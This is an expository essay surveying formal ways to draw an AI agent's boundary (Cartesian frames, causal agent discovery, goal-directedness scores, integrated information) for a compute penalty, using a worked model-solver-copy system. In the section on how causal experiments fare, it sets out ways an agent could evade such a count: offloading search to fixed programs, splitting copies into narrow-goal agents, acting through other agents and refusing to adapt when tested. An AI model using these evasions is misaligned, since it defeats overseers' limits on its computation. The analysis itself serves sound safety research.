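To put the worked system into a frame, let x be the model's choice, y the solver's answer and z a circumstance that neither affects. Each is 0 or 1, so there are eight worlds. For example, 011 is the world where x is 0 and y and z are 1. With the solver inside the boundary, the agent has four options and the environment has two states.

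| Agent's option | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | 000 | 001 |
| x = 0, y = 1 | 010 | 011 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 100 | 101 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 110 | 111 |

With the solver outside, the model has two options against four states.

| Agent's option | y = 0, z = 0 | y = 0, z = 1 | y = 1, z = 0 | y = 1, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| x = 1 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

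Both tables contain the same eight worlds and satisfy the definition. Garrabrant writes that many frames can share one set of worlds, and the formalism does not rank them. Leaving the copy aside, a designer who counts whatever is on the agent's side would count 1,010 units under one table and 10 under the other.

Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation, externalizing, that moves a choice out of the agent. It gives a slightly different result from relabeling the columns. When the solver starts inside the agent, the agent's four options form two groups, those with y = 0 and those with y = 1. Picking an option is the same as picking a group and having a rule for which member to use from each group. Externalizing gives the choice of group to the environment and leaves the rule with the agent. In symbols, if B is the set of groups, a rule is a function q that picks a member q(b) from each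 group b, and the new frame sends the rule q and the state (b, e) to the world q(b) · e.

There are four possible rules: x is always 0, x is always 1, x copies y, or x is the opposite of y. The environment also has four states, one for each pair of y and z. The table therefore has four rows and four columns, twice the size of the one in which the solver is only relabeled as outside.

The two additional rules allow the model to use the solver's answer. In Garrabrant's framework, observables take the place of inputs. An agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them wherever the property holds and the other everywhere else. In the table with two rows, the model can't make x depend on y, so it can't read the solver's answer. When the solver is inside the boundary, y is one of the agent's own decisions, and Garrabrant proves that no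 agent can observe a property it controls, except in degenerate cases where the environment has no states. Externalizing the solver makes y part of the environment and lets the agent observe it.

Externalizing can also leave the choice of group with the agent and give the rule to the environment. If the groups are sorted by x, the model picks x, and the environment picks a value for z and a rule that sets y given x, so the environment has eight states. This suits a solver that answers after receiving a question from the model.

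Internalizing brings part of the environment into the agent, but in general it doesn't undo externalizing. If we bring y back inside in the table of four rules, the agent again has four options after merging, one for each pair of x and y. But the environment now picks a rule that gives a value of z for each y, so it has four states instead of its original two, and z can now depend on the agent's choice of y, which it couldn't before. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, gives a simpler case in his Alignment Newsletter summary of Garrabrant's series. If rain is already part of Alice's environment, externalizing it does nothing, but internalizing it afterwards gives Alice control over whether it rains.

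| Frame | Options | States | What can depend on what | Compute on the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver inside | 4 | 2 | Nothing | 1,010 |
| Solver outside | 2 | 4 | Nothing | 10 |
| Solver externalized, model reads its answer | 4 | 4 | x on y | 10 |
| Solver externalized, solver reads the question | 2 | 8 | y on x | 10 |
| Solver externalized, then internalized | 4 | 4 | z on y | 1,010 |

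### Why the steps disappear

The numbers in the last column come from the description of the worked system and can't be derived from the frames. For example, the model can settle on x = 0 after 10 steps of computation or after 1,000. If the worlds record only x, y and z, the rows for these two options are identical and merge into one. Two agents that can bring about the same outcomes therefore have the same options, however much computation each one uses.

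Because of this, the table may not show whether the solver is inside the agent. Suppose the solver always gives the correct answer, so that the question x fixes the answer y. Only four of the eight worlds are then possible. With or without the solver, the agent has two options, one per question, against two values of z, and the table's entries are the same. The two frames are therefore identical, although the agent's compute differs by 1,000 units between them.

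A frame can also fail to distinguish delegating from not delegating. For example, suppose the worlds record only a final answer, 0 or 1, and the model can either give one of these answers itself or pass on whatever the solver finds.

| Model's option | Solver finds 0 | Solver finds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass on the solver's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the model commits itself never to delegate, the bottom row disappears. The two columns become identical and merge, which leaves a table with two rows and one column. Treating the model and solver as a single agent gives the same table, because together they can give either answer and nothing else affects the result. A model that never uses its solver therefore has the same frame as the model and solver combined, even though the first needs 10 units of computation and the second may use 1,010.

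### What recording the steps would settle

Including the number of steps in each world fixes this. The quick and slow ways of choosing x = 0 then lead to different worlds and stay on separate rows, so an objective can penalize the slow one more.

Someone has to add that detail by hand. Garrabrant and colleagues note that there is only one way to go from detailed worlds to a given coarse version, but many ways back, so an engineer can't recover the steps from the coarse table alone. Their method for refining a frame also gives the new details to the environment. The agent picks the coarse outcome, and the environment picks which detailed version occurs. Under this method the step count would be a circumstance, but a penalty is meant to influence an agent that decides how long to think. To make the step count a choice, the designer would have to write a separate row for each length of search.

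Even then, a record of steps doesn't show whose steps they were. A world might contain 1,010 steps, of which 10 ran on the model's machine. To attribute some or all of them to the model, the designer has to decide which machines belong to it, but the frame was supposed to determine that.

Control might be a way around this. Suppose the solver is outside the agent, and the model can choose whether to call it. The world has 1,010 steps if the model calls the solver and 10 if it doesn't. The model can ensure that more than 100 steps occur and can also prevent it, so it controls this property even though the solver isn't part of it. A designer could count only the compute the agent controls. This would exclude the training run, since none of the agent's options change it.

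But Garrabrant's definition of control is strict. Suppose we add one state in which the solver's server is down, so that calling it uses no extra compute. The model can still prevent a large search but can no longer ensure one, so it no longer controls whether one happens. The search would then not count as the agent's computation, even though the outage might occur only one day in a thousand. Garrabrant discusses a similar problem with an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella. If one possible state is that a meteor struck before the agent was born, the agent controls nothing. He solves this with an operation called assuming, which deletes the column with the meteor. A designer could delete the column with the outage in the same way, but then the count depends on which columns the designer deletes. The agent would also control an engineer's computation if she spent a week puzzling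 over its answer whenever she got one.

### Dividing objects and factoring states

Garrabrant's 2022 post *Boundaries vs Frames* contrasts two ways of separating an agent from its environment. Suppose the world consists of basic objects, such as atoms or the cells of the Game of Life, and each object can be in several states. A boundary divides the objects into those inside and those outside. A frame factors the possible states of the world, describing each one as a combination of an agent's state and an environment's state. Every boundary gives a frame, since the states of the objects inside and outside together make up the state of the world, but not every frame comes from a boundary.

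The copy in the worked system shows the difference. The model and the copy run the same program on two machines, and each machine outputs 0 or 1. The state 01 means that the model outputs 0 and the copy outputs 1. In one possible frame, the agent chooses what the program outputs, and the environment determines whether a fault reverses the copy's output.

| Program's output | Copy works | Copy has a fault |
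|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |

Each of the four states appears exactly once, so this is a proper factoring. But it doesn't match any division of the two machines, because the agent's choice changes the output of both. The agent is the program, wherever it runs. A count based on this frame would include the copy's 500 units alongside the model's 10, even if nobody knew where the copy was. Garrabrant has cases like this in mind when he says that physical objects are a poor guide to the edges of a gene, a meme or an algorithm. He expects such informational organisms to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

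Garrabrant also argues that if we start from a list of objects, half of the problem is already solved. Someone who describes the worked system as a model, a solver, a copy and a training run has already made most of the decisions about where a boundary could go. He warns that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because splitting the world into objects is a different kind of operation from drawing a boundary among them.

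The post also introduces thick boundaries, which belong to both the inside and the outside. Suppose the model and the solver exchange a one-bit message, and each also has one private bit. If the message belongs to both sides, each side has four states, but only eight of the 16 combinations are possible because the two sides must agree about the message. Once the message is known, every combination of the private bits is possible, so the message screens one side off from the other, much as a Markov blanket does. Unlike a Markov blanket, Garrabrant's condition concerns what is possible and doesn't need probabilities. He suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its thick boundary. In the worked system, this would put the training run's million units both inside and outside the agent, so the boundary wouldn't settle whether to include them in the total.

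Andrew Critch, who devised directed Markov blankets, objected to Garrabrant's terms. He wanted "boundary" to cover things like social boundaries, which rarely follow the physical division of the world into particles, and proposed the plainer words "partition" and "factorization" instead. Garrabrant fully agreed and said he meant his terms to apply only within that post. Another reader pointed out that Critch defines boundaries in terms of information, so they don't have to be physical. On this reading, the two differ mainly in what they want from the concept, since Critch wants a condition for recognizing an agent in a particular system and Garrabrant wants a language for agents in general.

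### What Garrabrant wanted from frames, and what came after

Shah warns readers not to expect a result that would show them, for example, how to find agents in a neural network. A frame takes the ability to choose as given, so it can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes how agency looks from the inside, once somebody has decided which part of the world to treat as choosing. Shah illustrates this with a deliberately strange frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The definition allows this frame, although nobody would want to call the atmosphere an agent.

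Garrabrant said he wanted to make inputs, outputs and time less basic, so that a theory of agency would depend less on where one draws the boundary. He also wanted to describe agents that overlap or contain one another, which game theory can't easily do. Frames don't include time explicitly, but they can represent it if each option is a complete policy and each world a complete history. Shah explains this with chess. Alice can't base her first move on Bob's reply to it, so his reply isn't observable in her frame for the whole game. If her first move is externalized, Bob's reply becomes observable to the Alice who chooses the remaining moves. As the game goes on, her past decisions become part of her environment and she can observe more. A compute budget based on the latest frame would leave out the steps the agent had already taken. That is acceptable for a price per step, but it would let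 the agent exceed a cap on total steps.

Garrabrant moved on to finite factored sets, a theory that aims to describe how things depend on one another without assuming notions like belief and agency at the start (AXRP podcast, episode 9, 2021). In *Boundaries vs Frames* he says that this theory was largely an attempt to find the one true way to factor the world, and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. He now thinks one may have to reason with several frames at once that have no common underlying factorization. A single true factorization would have given a designer some reason to choose one frame over another.

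Two more recent papers also address this boundary. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) separates models of the environment, models of the agent and models of the two running together. It gives an example of a finite system whose environment needs an infinite model to cover every possible input, but only a finite one to cover the inputs that can arise with a particular agent attached. Similarly, which columns merge in a Cartesian frame depends on which rows the agent has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, but leaves open how to define such frames and how to choose among them.

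*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies Descartes' division between mind and body to systems built on language models. The cut separates the trained model, which produces text, from an engineered program that runs tools, stores memory, sets permissions and decides when to stop. It is a real interface where developers can log calls and limit their frequency, so it is easier to monitor than most of the boundaries above. Engineers also choose where to place the cut. They could train the model to handle its own memory and stopping, which would move that computation to the model's side without necessarily changing the total. A log of calls would record that the model consulted the solver, but not that the solver used 1,000 units of computation to reply.

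### The four tests applied to frames

Cartesian frames don't give a unique boundary. The eight worlds can fill a table with four rows and two columns, each appearing once, in 8!/(4! · 2!) = 840 ways, ignoring the order of rows and columns. Only three of these tables put one of the variables x, y and z outside and the other two inside. The other 837 divide the worlds in ways that match no grouping of the three variables. Tables of other shapes, and tables in which worlds repeat, give many more boundaries. A designer can pick one because it is useful, but the theory gives no reason to call the others wrong.

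Like a Markov blanket, a Cartesian frame can cover computation done in several places. But it includes only decisions, and much computation involves no decision. A solver that always returns the correct answer adds nothing to the agent's options, however long it runs.

An agent can't easily shrink a frame that a designer fixes before the agent acts. The rows list everything the agent could do, including starting a copy or handing a task to a new subagent, so these moves only select a row and leave the table unchanged. If each world records every step that anyone performs in it, the steps of copies and subagents are recorded too. But if the designer leaves a machine out of the worlds, steps on that machine make no difference between rows, and a row that uses them merges with an otherwise identical row that doesn't. Redrawing the frame after each move removes this protection, because every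 task the agent hands over then becomes part of its environment.

Measurement is difficult because the table can be enormous and a single run reveals only one entry. An agent that sees five bits and answers with one has 2³² possible policies, so its table has about 4.3 billion rows. An auditor who watches the system run, or reads its log, sees only the world that actually occurred, not what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently or faced different circumstances.

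## Causal experiments: finding the agent by what it adapts to

Drawing a Cartesian frame requires first specifying which part of the world makes the choices. Experiments might identify that part. If we change what a choice leads to, and the system making the choice starts choosing differently, it was probably choosing for the sake of the results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and gives a procedure for finding agents.

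"Discovering Agents" contrasts a firm, which is an agent, with a rock, which isn't. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought of agents as systems moved by reasons.

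### Events and the rules behind them

Kenton and colleagues use diagrams of variables joined by arrows, as Pearl did, but their arrows stand for causes. An experimenter can therefore intervene on a variable, setting it by hand to see what else changes. The diagrams contain two kinds of variable. An object-level variable records something that happens, such as which way an animal turns. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which records the rule that produces the object-level variable from its causes. The mechanism behind a choice is the chooser's policy.

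The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. There are three object-level variables, each with its own mechanism. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, the mechanism for its position is the slip probability, and the mechanism for whether it gets the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on a given side.

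A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table gives the same calculation for other settings.

| Setting | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Move succeeds with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
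| Cheese arrives half the time, wherever the mouse is | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the game repeatedly and learns from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every round, so the mouse has time to adjust. An intervention on an object-level variable affects one round after the mouse has finished learning, so it can't adapt.

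### From experiments to a diagram of agents

The procedure begins with Algorithm 1, which draws a causal diagram from experiments. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter sets all the other variables to fixed values, varies the first, and checks whether the second changes. She repeats this for every ordered pair of variables. The mouse example has six variables, so she tests 30 pairs.

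She should find arrows between object-level variables, between mechanisms, and from each mechanism to its own variable. If she finds any other kind, such as an arrow from an event to a mechanism, the algorithm stops with an error. In the mouse example, the choice affects the position, which affects the cheese. The slip probability and the cheese probability also each have an arrow to the mouse's policy.

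These two arrows don't show the mouse's goal, since the mouse may respond to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting the cheese. Algorithm 1 therefore makes two more checks on every arrow between mechanisms.

In the first check, the experimenter takes the variable governed by the mechanism at the start of the arrow and cuts off that variable's effects. To test the ice, she makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, as in the last row of the table, and the mouse stops responding to how slippery the floor is. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese probability.

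The second check concerns the end of the arrow. The experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the results now has no reason to adapt its policy to anything. If the policy still changed, something other than the consequences of the choice would have to be the cause.

Arrows that pass both checks are called terminal, and each starts at something the agent values for its own sake. Only the arrow from the cheese probability to the mouse's policy is terminal.

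Algorithm 2 then labels the object-level variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

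Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Every agent responds optimally to every intervention.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always settles the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
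- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

Under weaker conditions the method still finds an agent's decisions, but it may also label some variables as decisions when they aren't.

The assumption that the agent responds optimally fits badly with a compute penalty. When the cheese probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, switching direction raises the mouse's chance of cheese from 0.30 to 0.70. If the penalty for working out that it should switch exceeds 0.40, the mouse does better to keep going right, and the experimenter sees no response. She could make a larger change, such as removing the ice and moving the cheese from certainly right to certainly left, so that switching raises the chance from 0 to 1. But with a penalty above 1, the mouse would never adapt, and the experiment could not detect that it is an agent.

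### Thermostats, frozen policies and the training run

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a policy that has already been trained does not adapt to the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy. They concede that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created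 them.

In the worked system, the model process alone is a frozen policy, so the method finds no agent and no compute to penalize. Including the training run produces an agent and adds 1,000,000 units to the count. Markov blankets and Cartesian frames allow the training run inside the boundary but give no reason to include it. The causal definition gives a reason, because the model's choices depend on their consequences only through training.

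It is less clear where the creation process ends. When zac_kenton (2022) summarized the paper in the forum post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey, who also researches causal models of agents, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. By this reasoning, one could trace the model's agency past the training run to the engineers who set it up, and from them to evolution.

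Everitt also mentioned an idea that might provide a stopping point. A "proper agent" would be agentic in itself, rather than inheriting its agency from the process that made it. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

A language model might qualify too. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a human in plain language that an action's consequences have changed. If a model is told in its instructions that the cheese is now on the left and changes its answer, it has adapted without retraining. The smallest system that adapts is then the model process, which uses 10 units of compute. So whether the training run counts may depend on whether the experimenter conveys the change in a message or by retraining the model.

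### Agents that share a goal

Kenton and colleagues also tried cases that break their assumptions. One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences only the human knows. The robot watches what the human does, and both receive the same utility. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this incorrect and hope to fix it by changing the grouping rule.

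For a compute penalty, the mistake is partly useful. The copy in the worked system pursues the same goal as the model. If an experimenter changes what achieves that goal and retrains each of them, both policies change, and the algorithm treats the two as one agent. This holds wherever the copy runs, even if it never sends the model a message. But the algorithm would also add an engineer to the agent if she wanted the same outcome, read the model's answer and spent a week working on it.

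The method can separate agents with different goals inside one program. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to pick an action. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the critic's rating of the chosen action. The algorithms find two agents. If the modeler leaves out the ratings and predictions and keeps only the action, the state of the world and the reward, the algorithms find one. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, though the second is less detailed.

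### Which variables the modeler includes

Dependence on the modeler extends beyond the actor-critic system. Kenton and colleagues write that a variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable only relative to the other variables in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer gives correct readings or doesn't.

If a modeler includes all three variables (the blueprint, the thermometer and its readings), she finds that the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its utility. If she leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only the readings, the blueprint is again a decision, but its utility is the kind of thermometer that results. Each of these answers is reasonable, because somebody chose the blueprint and somebody chose to produce that kind of thermometer.

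The worked system behaves in the same way. Suppose a designer counts the processes that compute an agent's decisions, plus any process that those decisions need in order to adapt. The solver's code is fixed, so retraining the model changes the questions the solver receives but not how it answers them. If the modeler records the solver's answer as a separate variable, the algorithm treats it as a chance variable. If the modeler records only the answer that the model, the solver and the copy produce together, that answer is a decision, and the designer counts the solver because it helps compute it.

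| Experiment and variables | What the algorithms find | Compute counted |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining and no message about the change | No agent | 0 |
| Retraining, with the three processes recorded separately | Model and copy as one agent | 1,000,510 |
| The same, but the copy has a goal of its own | Model and copy as two agents | 1,000,010 for the model |
| Retraining, with one variable for their joint answer | One agent | 1,001,510 |

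In the forum discussion, Kenton said he expected merging variables would not usually change whether the method finds an agent at all, though he had no results to show this. He agreed that merging can change the number of agents and which variables are decisions or utilities.

### Is the split between events and rules arbitrary?

Carey's main objection was that a physical system's variables don't come already sorted into object-level and mechanism variables. To apply the definition, someone must first decide what counts as a policy and whether the things that shape it represent the effects of the system's actions. The effects themselves can't shape the policy, because an action can't cause the policy that produced it. Carey asked how accurate an ant's beliefs about a coming battle would have to be to count as representations. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and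 concluded that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the split, but pointed to an appendix that derives it from a repeated game. In the appendix's example, a bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The modeler starts with only the object-level variables, which are the choice and the reward in each round. The policy in the second round depends on the first round's choice and reward. The modeler then drops those two variables from the diagram, which leaves a direct arrow from the rule that determines the reward to the second-round policy, and merges the matching mechanisms from the two rounds. The result is the same kind of diagram as the mouse's, and Algorithm 2 finds the agent in it.

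This reply works for systems that repeat a task many times and change their policies only between rounds. An agent that does a long task once has no rounds to compare. If an agent rewrites its own plans halfway through, events within a round affect its policy, and an arrow of that kind makes Algorithm 1 stop with an error. A modeler could divide the task into shorter rounds but would have to decide where to divide it.

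In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues took the objection further, although MacDermott and Everitt had both worked on the earlier paper. Their example is a mouse that can see where the cheese is before moving. A modeler can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary event or as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues regard the two resulting diagrams as essentially the same causal model, but the earlier method finds an agent only in the one with mechanisms. The same difficulty arises with a model that reads a message about the cheese. If the message is an object-level variable, the model is following a fixed policy that takes messages as input, and nothing has adapted.

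### Decisions without hardware

Even after the variables are chosen, the output is only a labeled diagram. Kenton and colleagues call the diagram with mechanisms a physical representation of the system and the one with decisions and utilities a decision-theoretic representation, but neither shows which hardware computes a decision.

Suppose a computer in another building steers the mouse by radio. The experimenter makes the same changes to the ice and the cheese, and the mouse responds as before, so she draws the same diagram, even though the computation now happens elsewhere and there may be much more of it. The diagram also wouldn't change if the mouse read the better direction off a card, because, as with Markov blankets, a table of stored answers looks the same as a search.

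To count the computation behind a decision, an auditor has to trace which machines produced the decision's value. In the worked system, as with Cartesian frames, the figures come from the description of the processes, and the experiments only select some of those figures. If several machines contribute to one decision, the method has no rule for dividing the computation among them.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

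MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues some goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options,

MEG = max over π of E[log π(choice) − log(1/n)],

where E is the average over what the system actually does. Each π is the most random policy that reaches some particular level of success at the goal. Using the whole range of levels means that a system can score above zero without being perfect.

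Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

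MacDermott and colleagues' measure needs no mechanism variables, and a frozen policy can score highly on it without its training run. The model process alone would therefore qualify as goal-directed, whereas the earlier method finds no agent there. For the worked system, this could lower the count from about a million units to 10.

It doesn't single out a boundary either. Suppose the model and the solver each output one bit, the task succeeds only if both bits are right, and they always are. The score is 0.69 if we treat either bit alone as a decision and 1.39 if we treat both as decisions. Picking the highest score would favor large agents because they make more decisions, and picking the highest score per decision would leave a tie because each decision contributes the same amount.

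MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid world with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The agent's score fell toward zero as they made it act randomly more often. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal, the best policy's score against that goal was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Success is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to reach a goal when many policies would reach it. A mild optimizer with an easy target, such as making 1,000 paperclips, might therefore score low even if it did a lot of computation.

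When the measure searched for whatever goal best explained the behavior, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal.

MacDermott and colleagues list several limits of their score. Computing it may be infeasible for large systems, and it requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if the modeler overlooks the variable that the system's goal depends on. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is a later paper on the subject.

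### Integrated information theory and the exclusion rule

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness rather than agency, also defines its objects by intervention, but it claims that each one has a single correct boundary. *System Integrated Information* (2022) starts from the fact that experience exists and examines what a physical system must be like to support it. "Physical" means that someone can observe and manipulate the system, and its units must be able both to have effects and to be affected.

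Integrated information theory gives every candidate set of units a number, φ_s, for how strongly the set is integrated. The set's present state specifies information about the set's own causes and effects, and φ_s measures how much of that information is lost when the set is cut into parts in the way that makes the least difference. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) notes that φ_s is very sensitive to places where parts interact weakly or in only one direction.

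Many overlapping sets of units can have positive φ_s. The exclusion postulate requires a definite set, so the theory selects the one with the highest φ_s among those that overlap, then repeats the search among the remaining units. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) justifies this with a principle of maximal existence, which holds that when several candidate entities share units, the one that exists is the one with the greatest claim to existence, as measured by φ_s.

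In the example system, φ_s might be 2 for the model, 3 for the model and solver together, and 1 for any larger set that contains the model (these numbers are invented). The pair has the highest value, so the boundary goes around it, and the compute inside is 1,010. The training run would probably stay outside, since it affected the model but the model never affected it. If the model sent the solver fewer messages and the pair's value fell to 1.5, the model alone would have the highest value, and the count would drop to 10 even if the solver did as much work as before.

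The calculation needed to find the winning set grows enormously with the number of units. Four units form 15 candidate sets, with 25 ways in total to cut one of them in two. Twenty units form more than a million sets, with about 1.7 billion cuts, and 100 units allow about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ cuts. *Only what exists can cause* answers that a system needn't perform these measurements to exist. Even if that is true, an auditor would have to perform them to find where the system ends.

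A common objection to integrated information theory is that it can treat two systems differently even when they behave identically and do similar amounts of work. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer can replace a circuit that contains loops with a longer circuit in which signals travel only forward, and both will give the same outputs for the same inputs. One-way connections are easy to cut, so the forward version has little or no integrated information. The theory can then find a large unified entity in the first circuit and none in the second. Defenders of the theory can accept this because they hold that consciousness depends on a system's internal causes, not its behavior, but it would be a serious defect in a limit on search.

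The size of φ_s doesn't measure computation either. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) reports that infinitely many systems satisfy every postulate, including exclusion, with arbitrarily large integrated information. A system can be very hard to divide and still take few steps. The theory also works with physical units such as logic gates. Programs share gates, so the winning set might be a small part of a chip, unrelated to the program's boundary.

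### How causal experiments fare on the four tests

If two engineers apply Kenton and colleagues' method to the same variables, and their system meets the five assumptions, they will get the same labels. Markov blankets and Cartesian frames don't guarantee that much agreement. But the engineers can still disagree about which variables to include, and the totals in the table above range from 0 to 1,001,510. Exclusion gives a unique answer by definition, apart from possible ties, but only after somebody has chosen the units.

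The causal method is good at finding copies. A copy that stops reporting to the model might fall outside a Markov blanket, but it still adapts for the sake of the same utility, so the algorithms still group it with the model. The method handles tools less well. A solver with fixed code never adapts, so the method doesn't count it as a decision-maker, however long it searches, unless the modeler combines its answer with the model's.

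An agent could exploit both facts by moving its search into fixed programs, or by giving each copy a narrower goal, such as an accurate intermediate report, so that the copies count as separate agents. It could also work through other agents. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which one agent can affect its own reward only by giving another agent a reason to act differently, and their algorithm labels the first agent's choice as a chance variable. An agent that recognizes an experiment could also refuse to adapt.

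Experiments also take a lot of compute. Testing by retraining whether the model's policy responds to a single change requires at least two training runs, which would use 2,000,000 units, about twice the compute of the original system. Kenton estimated that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This accounts for the number of pairs to test, but the algorithm as written may also have to try every combination of values of the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each.

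Kenton and colleagues think the method is more promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Everitt said in the forum discussion that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms were available, because the work's main value is to clarify concepts. A compute penalty requires more than clear concepts, because the method must produce a number for a particular system while that system is running.

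## Whether an agent has one correct boundary, and the ones fixed by convention

Each of the three methods above yields a boundary only after someone chooses which blanket to prefer, which frame to write down or which variables to record. Better mathematics might remove the need for that choice, but David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that it is unavoidable. They claim that any measurement of a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on a reference frame, which is a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand.

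### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel and colleagues adapt a 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Their version requires an agent to have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adjust its behavior to pursue them. They argue that an observer can't check any of these four requirements without a prior commitment, and they use a thermostat as their running example.

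The observer first has to say whether the thermostat is the box on the wall or the box and the heater together. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick that may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it.

A system has to do more than move to be the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To identify the source, Abel and colleagues rely on the causal method of Kenton and colleagues. The method's answer depends on which variables the modeler includes. An observer who records only the temperature and the switch will credit the thermostat with turning on the heat, while one who also records the person who set the dial may credit that person.

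Almost any system can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Behavior can't rule such goals out. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, fits anything a system does, because it makes every action equally good. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as preferring simple goals, or Daniel Dennett's suggestion that a system has goals if describing it that way is useful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also uses the thermostat to argue against defining agency by behavior alone. It adds that behavior can hide agency, since a brain whose body can't carry out its intentions is no less an agent.

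Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change. It turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output changes with the temperature. But it always gives the same output for the same reading, so an observer could also say that it never changes.

### What frame-dependence does and doesn't show

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Their claim that each condition needs a prior commitment is hard to dispute, and it fits the cases of blankets, frames and experiments. But their examples don't establish their further claim that the commitment is arbitrary. Two frames can give different answers about the thermostat without being equally good. A frame in which rocks have goals predicts nothing that physics doesn't, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive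 or explanatory power might be a way to choose between frames.

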